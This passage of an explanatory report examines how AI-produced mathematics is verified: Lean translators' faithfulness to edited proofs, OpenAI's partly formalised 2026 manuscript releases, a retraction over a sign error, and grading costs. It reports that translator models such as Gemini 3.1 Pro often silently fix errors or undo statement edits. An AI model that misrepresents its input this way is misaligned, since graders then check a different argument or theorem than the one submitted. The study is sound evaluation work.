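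| ProofFlow | 32.6% | 24.4% | 27.0% | 20.2% | 28.6% | 32.9% |

The first four models are small systems trained to prove formal statements, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is a general-purpose model. On number and symbol edits, these five averaged an FR of 6.3%. ProofBridge and ProofFlow, which were built to translate proofs, averaged 41.8% and 26.1%, so they too restored the original more often than not. In one edited proof, 4 was written as 5², and ProofBridge changed the 5² back to 2².

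The highest rates for deletions are misleading because about two thirds of the faithful outputs from Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B contained no proof, so they preserved the gap only by accident. Without these outputs, the model's FR falls to 12.9% on miniF2F and 39.6% on MATH-500.

Every model followed edits to the statement more often than edits to the proof. ProofBridge's FR on miniF2F rose to about 80%, perhaps because a translator tries to produce a proof that fits the statement. But Gemini 3.1 Pro undid even the statement edits in at least 73% of the outputs that could be classified. A grader that relied on Gemini's translation could check a different theorem from the one the student was asked to prove.

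RR is not a false acceptance rate, because Gui and colleagues classified outputs whether or not Lean accepted them. Lean could reject a translation that restored the right number. They also counted a gap as repaired if one short tactic filled it, though an olympiad grader might have forgiven the omission. They prompted the translator to write Lean code that compiles, which encourages it to correct a false step. Telling it to leave errors alone might reduce such corrections.

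Even so, the results are a serious problem for grading written reasoning this way, because a translator that can prove the theorem on its own can repair a flawed argument, and better provers will be able to repair more. Pseudo-Formalization therefore compares its translation with the original, but this again relies on a language model's judgement. Gui and colleagues had two models judge whether 200 Lean outputs matched the written proofs, and the models disagreed on 15.5% of them.

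A correct proof can also fail because it is translated badly. With one attempt at each unedited proof in miniF2F, ProofBridge produced a translation that passed Lean's check and matched both the statement and the proof only 21.3% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 17.2% of the time. The wording of a proof affects its translation, even though it doesn't affect the kernel's check. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's success rate rose from 1.2% to 12.7% when another model paraphrased the proofs without changing the mathematics.

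### Partial coverage in OpenAI's October release

Developers can avoid the translation problem by treating the Lean proof as the evidence and the written paper as an explanation. In August 2026, OpenAI published Lean proofs for all ten results in a 249-page collection, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). A reader who trusted Lean's kernel only had to check that the formal statements matched the results claimed in the collection.

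The October release was much larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, but formal proofs covered a smaller share of it. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems, or about 156. That is far more formal mathematics than in August, when OpenAI presented ten selected results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises further formalisations, so the 42% describes only the first few days. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a warning from the release's notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

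Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Such dependence is common in the release. A 62-page paper on whether an algorithm can determine which equations have solutions in fractions, for instance, uses two other new results from the release. Referees may check such a paper correctly and still accept a false theorem if they trust a faulty result from another paper. A complete Lean proof must include a proof of every result it uses beyond the permitted axioms, so Lean's kernel would reject the step containing the sign error.

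The 42% still needs careful interpretation because, when Leech and colleagues wrote, no one had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI also claimed full solutions to only 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%, and a correct Lean proof of a special case can leave the full problem unsolved.

### Cost and coverage

Epoch AI, which published FrontierMath Erdős, describes checking written proofs as extremely labour-intensive. Refereeing First Proof's second batch works out at about a day and a half of specialist time per solution, and the organisers would need to repeat that work for every new system. Lean checks a finished proof without any expert time, and anyone can repeat the check. The effort goes into writing the formal proof and making sure its statement is right.

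| Method | Cost of grading a solution | What it can grade | Main risk in a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist referees | About 1.5 days of work at First Proof | Written proofs in any field with willing specialists | A flaw they all miss |
| Automated judge | From under a cent for an olympiad proof to about $8 for a research paper | Any written proof | A flaw it misses or fills in itself |
| Lean check of a formal proof | Little to check, but often a lot to write | Theorems that can be stated with available definitions | A statement that differs from the problem |
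| Translation into Lean, then a check | A translation, a Lean check and a comparison with the original | About a fifth of correct miniF2F proofs with the best translator | A repair to the student's argument |

At First Proof's pace, specialists would need about 330 working days to grade the 216 or so October problems without a complete Lean proof, and probably longer, since First Proof chose problems with short human proofs. One of the longest October papers, at 199 pages, proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. It has a Lean proof, whose formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's standard definition of the function. An expert can compare that statement with the paper's claim in a few minutes, but would still have to read the whole paper to judge how well it explains the proof.
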